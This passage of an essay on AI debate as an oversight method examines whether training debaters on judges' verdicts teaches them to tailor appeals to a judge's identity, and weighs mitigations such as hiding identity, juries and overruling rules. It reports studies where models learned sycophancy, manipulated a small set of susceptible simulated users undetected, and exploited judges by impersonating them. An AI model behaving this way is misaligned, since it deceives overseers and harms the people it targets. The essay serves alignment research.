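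Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, came closer to Carl's case by counting only agreement with something the model should have corrected, qualified or resisted. They tested 14 models on 3,298 messages that invited such agreement. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of agreement by 6.97 percentage points. However, a conversation with a different user also raised it, while a long analytical text slightly lowered it. Part of the effect is therefore not tailoring to the individual, since any personal conversation seems to make models more agreeable.

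The source of this inclination is less clear. The usual explanation is that models learn to flatter because human raters reward it. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) cites evidence that larger models, and models trained to follow instructions, are more sycophantic on political questions when the context shows whether the user is liberal or conservative.

But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak preference for agreement in three sets of human ratings. In the set with the strongest preference, people preferred the more agreeable response 35.5 percent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 percent of the time. The preference was often strongest where the user was right. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, people on the website Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while raters in a project designed to collect diverse values slightly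 favoured the less agreeable one.

Model judges can add to the problem. The same researchers trained a small Llama model with a judge whose scoring rules emphasized values such as empathy and social harmony. The trained model agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than models trained with rules that played those values down. The researchers chose these values because they were likely to have this effect, so the result shows that it can happen but not how often.

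### How rewarding verdicts could teach tailoring

Training on verdicts could strengthen this inclination in five steps.

1. The model receives a question, a side to defend, and a description of the judge or a record of the judge's past verdicts.
2. It writes several arguments, which differ by chance. One tells Carl about the Air Force's research on carbon dioxide, and another doesn't mention it.
3. The judge reads the debates and picks the winners, and the verdicts become the rewards.
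4. Training makes the model more likely to write the arguments that won when it next sees a similar description.
5. After debates before many different judges, the model has learned which appeals work with which descriptions.

In the simplest form of this training, each update changes the log-odds that the model makes a given appeal in proportion to

p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₀)

where p is how often it already makes the appeal before such a judge, w₁ is its chance of winning with the appeal, and w₀ is its chance of winning without it. If the appeal wins more often, the model makes it more often, whether or not it is evidence for the answer.

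The formula also shows why sycophantic models, which are already inclined to tailor their arguments, have a head start in learning to do so. A model that appeals to a judge's identity in 10 percent of its arguments will at first learn about nine times as fast as one that does so in 1 percent, because 0.1 × 0.9 is about nine times 0.01 × 0.99. A model that never makes such an appeal can't learn from its success.

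Debaters learn an appeal more slowly when it helps them only a little, and the randomness of individual verdicts may hide the gain for a long time. If an appeal raises the chance of winning by less than half a percentage point, roughly the amount by which personal data increased persuasion in the trial by Hackenburg and colleagues, a short training run could easily fail to teach it.

Developers often train one model to play both sides, so an appeal that it learned while defending a falsehood may also turn up when it defends the truth. If the honest debater starts mentioning Carl's military service, that doesn't prove the appeal helps the honest side.

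### Learning to single out a few users

The best evidence that training can teach a model to treat people differently comes from chatbots rather than debaters. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to earn approval from simulated users. In one setting, the model played a therapist, and users talked to it about temptations such as drugs or theft. Most users approved of sound advice, but some approved when the model encouraged the harmful behaviour. The model saw background information about each user, but nobody told it to treat the two groups differently.

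The model learned to target users who rewarded encouragement even when they made up only 2 percent of users. It encouraged them and gave the rest proper advice. In the main experiment, the targeted users' backgrounds hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the therapist, but the model also learned to target them without such hints, because any clue that distinguished the groups was enough.

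The targeting was also hard to detect. With 2 percent of users susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, because those tests didn't contain the clues that triggered the behaviour. A developer who examined the arguments a debater makes to average judges could likewise miss what it says to Carl. Ordinary safety examples did little to stop the targeting, even when they made up three quarters of the training data.

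This setting involved personal vulnerability rather than values or group identity. A second setting was closer to political tailoring. The model inferred users' opinions from how they asked about political topics, and it learned during training to agree strongly with even the most extreme views. It was already quite sycophantic on these questions before training.

The users were all simulated, and real people might not reward such behaviour as reliably. The simulated users also had no second speaker to warn them. If an opponent can make a tailored appeal backfire, w₁ falls below w₀ and training discourages the appeal. The experiment therefore shows that models can learn to target people, but not whether targeting would persist in a debate.

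### What changes when the judge is anonymous

Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid raters who score its answers, so it can learn only what works on them on average. In their therapy setting, a model that couldn't tell users apart would lose far more approval than it gained if it encouraged everyone.

Suppose that an appeal to patriotism raises a debater's chance of winning by 6 points before judges like Carl and lowers it by 4 before everyone else. If 30 percent of the judges are like Carl and the debater can't tell which, using the appeal on everyone lowers its average chance of winning by 1 point (0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 4 = −1), so training discourages it. If half are like Carl, using it on everyone raises the average by 1 point, and the debater learns to do so. The break-even point is 40 percent. A debater that can see descriptions of the judges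 would learn to use the appeal on those like Carl even if they were only 2 percent of the pool, though slowly, because it would seldom meet one.

Anonymity therefore protects judges with unusual weaknesses, but not judges whose weaknesses are common in the pool. If nearly all the judges come from one party, a debater can learn to flatter that party without being given a description of any judge. It can also learn tactics that work on almost everybody, such as the jargon in the detective-story debates.

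Judges can also reveal who they are. Williams and colleagues note that a model can learn about raters who talk to it before scoring it. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), models inferred people's political views from their earlier conversations, and people tended to rate these inferences as somewhat or very accurate. If Carl asks a debater whether the government paid for a temperature study, he gives it a hint about his politics.

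### Training against a judge that never changes

When one model judges every debate, the debaters learn during training what works on it, so they don't need a description of it. Kenton and colleagues trained a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class against a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. Without an opponent, this model was impersonating the judge or a critic in about 90 percent of its answers by 30 percent of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60 percent. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

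A critic prevented most of this. The solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 percent with a critic and 72.6 percent without. Training on the correct answers instead of the judge's verdicts gave 77.3 percent, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap. The researchers put more weight on what happened after the peak, when accuracy held up with the critic but declined without it. A developer without the correct answers wouldn't know to stop training at the peak.

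The good result depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards length. Nearly two thirds of the solver's answers are correct at the start of training, so most of those wins were probably against correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, debate training leads players to exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. They also discuss a similar experiment in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to mislead a weaker judge with spurious objections.

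Instructions to be honest didn't help much. One prompt told the critic to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, and another told it to make the strongest case against the solver, but training produced the same nitpicking critic from both. Rewards could also override bad instructions. A solver told to give wrong answers learned to solve the problems instead. A rule against appealing to a judge's identity might therefore do little if such appeals kept winning and went unpenalized.

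An earlier experiment was more encouraging. The debaters in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) practised on questions about long texts, with an even chance of having to defend the wrong answer, and the judge became more accurate. These experiments show that training finds a judge's weaknesses, but the debaters adapted to a judge in general, not to a particular person's values or identity, so we don't know whether training would find Carl's weaknesses.

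Kenton and colleagues offer one reason to expect that debaters would learn to tailor without being told to. When they trained on a fifth of the problems, the solver's ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than its ability to solve them did. They suspect that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every problem, whereas each problem requires somewhat different mathematics. Carl's loyalties are also the same whether the question is about carbon dioxide or vaccines, but the isotope evidence helps only with carbon dioxide. A model that debates many subjects before judges like him could learn to appeal to veterans well before it learns much climate science.

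## What limits the effect of tailoring on verdicts

The simplest way to stop a debater from appealing to a judge's identity as a veteran is to not tell the debater that the judge is a veteran. A developer could also give both debaters the same information, help judges notice appeals to their loyalties, put judges with different values on a panel, or change the rules of the debate. All of these measures can fail, and several would also hinder the honest debater.

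### Withholding the judge's identity

In the earlier example where tailoring gained 0.6 for the dishonest debater and 0.3 for the honest one, hiding Carl's identity would raise accuracy from 50 percent to 57. But if the gains were reversed, tailoring by both sides would raise accuracy from 57 percent to 65, and hiding his identity would bring it back down to 57. The honest debater would no longer know to mention that a Republican secretary of state accepted the science, which might have made the true answer easier for Carl to accept.

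Hiding a judge's identity is also difficult once the judge writes anything. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) tested two models on posts from Debate.org and Reddit. Both reliably inferred the writers' politics, even from posts that weren't about politics. They did much better when the researchers combined predictions from several posts by the same person and gave more weight to the confident ones. A judge who asks three questions reveals less than someone with years of forum posts, but debaters have more text to draw on if they can see the judge's earlier sessions.

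People also volunteer information. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model extracted an average of nine personal attributes from each of 240 synthetic conversations. Its first guesses about demographic and socioeconomic attributes were right 80.4 percent of the time, largely because such details tend to be explicit. Conversations about mental health invite disclosure, so Carl would probably reveal less while judging a climate debate. Still, he might well begin a question about exhaust gases by saying he fixed trucks for the Army.

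A developer could filter what judges write for demographic cues. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), human auditors checked 120 social-media posts that had passed such a filter. They could infer the author's politics from only one post, though they could still sometimes infer gender or marital status. A model may notice cues that people miss. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which a model that has certified a chat history as safe then tries to guess the user's age, gender and country from it. A developer could run this test on judges' questions, with the debater making the guesses.

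Imperfect concealment can still be useful. In the earlier example, an appeal to patriotism was worth making only if the debater was at least 40 percent sure that the judge was like Carl. A filter that keeps the debater less sure than that removes the incentive. However, debaters may be overconfident. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a small case study, found that six leading models misjudged authors' ages and that their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. An overconfident debater might tailor its argument to the wrong person, though training would discourage this if it made the debater lose verdicts.

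But if developers hide everything about the judge, the honest debater can't find out what the judge has misunderstood. Developers could compromise by revealing the judge's doubts but not the judge's identity. If Carl asks about city weather stations, another model could tell the debaters only that the judge doubts the temperature readings. This would reveal less about Carl than his own words would, and the honest debater could still answer him.

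### Giving both sides the same information

If debaters will guess who the judge is anyway, a developer might prefer to give both an accurate description of the judge. An experimenter could give it only to the honest debater, but in real use nobody knows which debater is honest.

Equal information restores the accuracy of a plain debate only if both sides gain equally from it. It also helps each debater recognise what the other is doing. A debater who doesn't know that Carl was in the Army may not see why its opponent keeps mentioning the Air Force, and so may not reply.

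In Rahman and colleagues' experiment with model judges, giving both debaters the judge's persona did no harm on average, but it may have done harm in clash cases. A developer who gives debaters descriptions of judges could check for this by withholding the description in a random sample of debates on questions with known answers. If judges are less accurate when debaters have the description, it is helping the false side more than the true side. The check would take thousands of verdicts and require clash cases with known answers.

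### Helping judges notice the appeal

A judge who notices that an appeal is irrelevant may discount it. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, 59 percent of the judges who saw a rhetorical tactic chose the side that used it, compared with the 50 percent expected if tactics had no effect. The figure was 48 percent among judges who identified the side using the tactic and 63 percent among the rest. If noticing caused the whole difference, the tactics would have gained nothing if every judge had noticed them. Raising the share who noticed from 30 to 60 percent would have lowered the overall figure from 59 to 54 percent, removing about half of the gain.

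Noticing may not have caused the difference, though, because judges were asked about bias after giving their verdict, and someone who has just decided against a speaker has a reason to call that speaker manipulative. The 33 judges who identified the specific tactic also chose the side using it 46 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the others, but that difference could be due to chance.

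An organiser could warn judges before the debate. Carl might read that both debaters know his background, and that neither his party nor his military service bears on what warmed the planet. This would sound less like an attack on his party coming from the organiser than from the honest debater. But Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which generic warnings and labels on AI-generated content were not enough to help people.

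It may be better to tell judges what to look for, since those who focused on physical evidence in the detective stories were right more often than the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide. They point to proposals for courtroom checklists and say that such measures have made different judges' decisions more consistent. However, more consistent decisions aren't necessarily more accurate, and a checklist might lead ten Republican judges to agree on the wrong answer about the climate.

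A general instruction to be objective does little by itself, at least for models. In Kenton and colleagues' training runs, a judge assessing a solution without a critic was told to "ignore persuasive language" and consider only whether the answer was correct. The solver still learned to win by impersonating the judge. The judge's instructions also included a more specific rule, to count a solution as wrong if it relied on an advanced result without proving it.

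A specific rule for Carl might be to ask whether each statement would support the answer equally well if he belonged to the other party. The remark about Washington and his truck fails this test, and so does the honest debater's mention of a Republican secretary of state. The isotopes pass, but so do the record highs of 1936, because they are weak evidence for a reader of any party. The rule would therefore catch appeals to identity but miss facts that a debater had selected to suit him.

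Another approach is to keep only the verdicts that judges are sure of. Carro and colleagues found that people who had read a debate were right 61.3 percent of the time overall, but 75.0 percent when their stated confidence was at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6 percent of the verdicts met this standard. This approach is also unlikely to work as well in clash cases, where a judge may be confident out of loyalty. Rewarding debaters only for confident verdicts would also train them to make judges confident, and the consultants in the same study raised people's confidence without making them more accurate.

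### Panels of judges with different values

An appeal that flatters one judge may repel another, so a panel could make tailoring less effective even when the debaters know every member. Panels can also correct ordinary mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* reviews mathematical results, beginning with Condorcet's, about when a group decides better than its members would alone.

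Suppose three judges are each right 60 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right 21.6 percent of the time (0.6³), and exactly two are right 43.2 percent of the time (3 × 0.6² × 0.4), so the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time. If all three go wrong on the same questions, the majority is right only 60 percent of the time, the same as a single judge.

Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, has proposed "debate-by-jury" as a partial remedy for debaters who steer towards a judge's blind spots. In a talk at Cambridge, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) argued that juries help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but can amplify errors when jurors share a bias.

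The earlier formula shows how both could happen. Suppose the dishonest debater makes an appeal that shifts the log-odds by 0.4 in their favour with judges like Carl, while the honest debater argues plainly. The same appeal shifts the log-odds by 0.4 against the dishonest debater with a Democrat whose identity inclines them towards the truth, and has no effect on a neutral judge. Apart from the effects of their leanings and the appeal, the judges make mistakes independently.

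| Judges | Right after a plain debate | Right after the appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Carl alone | 57% | 48% |
| Three judges like Carl | 61% | 46% |
| Carl, a Democrat and a neutral judge, who all hear the same appeal | 77% | 76% |
| The same three, who each hear a different appeal worth 0.4 with them | 77% | 64% |

The appeal does more damage to a panel of three Carls than to Carl alone, because it pushes each one's accuracy below 50 percent, and a majority vote is then less accurate than a single judge. It does almost no damage to the mixed panel. But this protection depends on every judge reading the same speeches, since debaters who can address each judge privately can tailor an appeal to each one. A mixed panel also does little about biases that the parties share, and finding people with different values for every debate costs more than hiring one judge.

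Carro and colleagues tested panels of people, though not panels chosen to disagree about politics. They grouped existing individual judgments into panels and counted the votes. The majority was right 43.1 percent of the time before the debates and 62.5 percent afterwards. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8 and 65.3 percent.

Most of this improvement came from the debates, not the voting. Individual judges in the same data were right 61.3 percent of the time after reading a debate, so simple voting added about 1 point and weighted voting about 4. The percentages suggest there were 72 panels, in which case the two ways of voting differed by only two correct verdicts. Weighted voting also has a weakness in clash cases, because it gives the most influence to the surest judges, who may also be the most loyal.

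Discussion didn't make the human judges more accurate. Among people who discussed a debate in small groups, accuracy was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after it. Discussion could make model judges less accurate. When Carro and colleagues required three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. Copies that held the minority view often switched to the majority's answer. When no consensus was required, they abandoned a right answer more often (25.8 percent) than a wrong one (17.7 percent). Having judges vote before they hear one another's opinions is therefore safer.

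None of the panel arrangements significantly improved the models' overall accuracy, and seven judges did no better than three. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent in seven-judge panels that combined different models and demographic personas. But the researchers varied the models and personas together, so it isn't clear which mattered.

Models are poor jurors because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences are logically related. The panel's majority was right on 72.0 percent of the items in the main dataset, and the best single model on 71.8 percent. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right on about 94 percent. Kohli converts the correlation between errors into an effective number of votes:

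Effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 9/4.13, or about 2.2 votes. An unlimited number of such judges would provide only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, but they closed at most 11 percent of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy, even when they used the correct answers.

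Other tests of model juries also found only small gains in accuracy. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that the best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61 percent of the time, compared with 89.55 percent for the best single judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that using five votes from the same small model instead of one raised accuracy only from 46.3 to 48.2 percent, and that mixing models from different families was not enough to make their errors independent.

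People did better on Kohli's measure, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes depending on the dataset, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. But the "correct" answer to each item was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so a mistake that most of them shared would have counted as correct. This makes the comparison too favorable to human juries, especially for biases like Carl's, which millions of people may share.

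### Changing the rules of the debate

Irving proposed a rule that lets one debater overrule the judge on a limited number of questions. Alice tries to convince the judge of a claim, and Bob tries to refute her. Along the way, the judge answers small questions, such as whether a particular step follows. The rule assumes that the judge would be wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. Bob may mark up to that fraction of questions and replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes whenever the debate reaches one of them.

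If both debaters were unlimited in ability, Alice could win exactly when she had an argument that would succeed despite any errors Carl made on that fraction of questions. Suppose Alice is arguing that nature caused the warming, and her case depends on Carl agreeing that a remark about federal truck rules supports it. Bob can mark questions of that kind and reverse Carl's answers, so appealing to this blind spot is useless to her. If Alice is arguing for the true answer, Bob can also reverse Carl's answers about isotopes, and she will need another line of evidence, such as the cooling of the upper atmosphere.

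Bob can't write down in advance how he would treat every possible question. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts. Whenever a question comes up, the organisers ask Cliff whether to overrule the judge, then reset him so that earlier questions can't influence his next answer. They also test him on a random sample of questions to check that he doesn't overrule too often. Irving points out that Cliff would have to work out a great deal beforehand, which might be very hard.

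In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε without known answers to check the judge's against. He also worried that Bob would have too much power, because all the questions relevant to a particular dispute may be a tiny fraction of those a judge could face, so Bob could overrule every one of them.

For example, if Carl would be wrong on 2 percent of questions and only 1 percent concern the climate, Bob could use half of his allowance to reverse every answer Carl gives about the climate. An honest Alice could then win only by building her case from questions that aren't about the climate, such as how a mass spectrometer works.

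Irving replied that there are two ways to choose ε. When a larger team of experts with more time can give better answers, developers can compare these with the judge's to estimate how often the judge is wrong. Otherwise, they could raise ε until debate stops being useful for the work they need done, then lower it slightly. Irving conceded that the second method "isn't amazing", since it sets ε by what is practical rather than what is safe. More time and expertise would also help less with errors of loyalty than with errors of attention, because a team of Carl's friends could study the question for a month and still share his reasons for wanting the answer to be no.

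Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected to treating a judge's error rate as a fixed number. Tired or hurried people make mostly random mistakes, but manipulated people err in a predictable direction. If tailoring works, Carl's error rate depends partly on what the debaters know about him, and an estimate made under ordinary conditions will be too low.

Other protocols also need an argument that still holds despite a few mistakes. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) breaks a problem into subproblems and measures how easily wrong answers to them could overturn the conclusion. If this sensitivity is ρ at each of d levels, the protocol catches a wrong answer by Alice with probability 1/ρᵈ. With a sensitivity of 3 and two levels, it catches one in nine, so fragile arguments take much more computation to check.

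Supporting each step with several independent pieces of evidence can make an argument less fragile. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras rely on this in prover-estimator debate, a protocol for arguments whose flaws are hard to locate. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a forum post by a self-described outsider to the field, takes up a problem they left open, which is that consulting the judge can't establish whether the evidence is independent. For Carl, the isotopes and the cooling of the upper atmosphere may not be independent. They come from different instruments and different physics, but if he distrusts the government scientists who reported both, he can reject them for the same reason.
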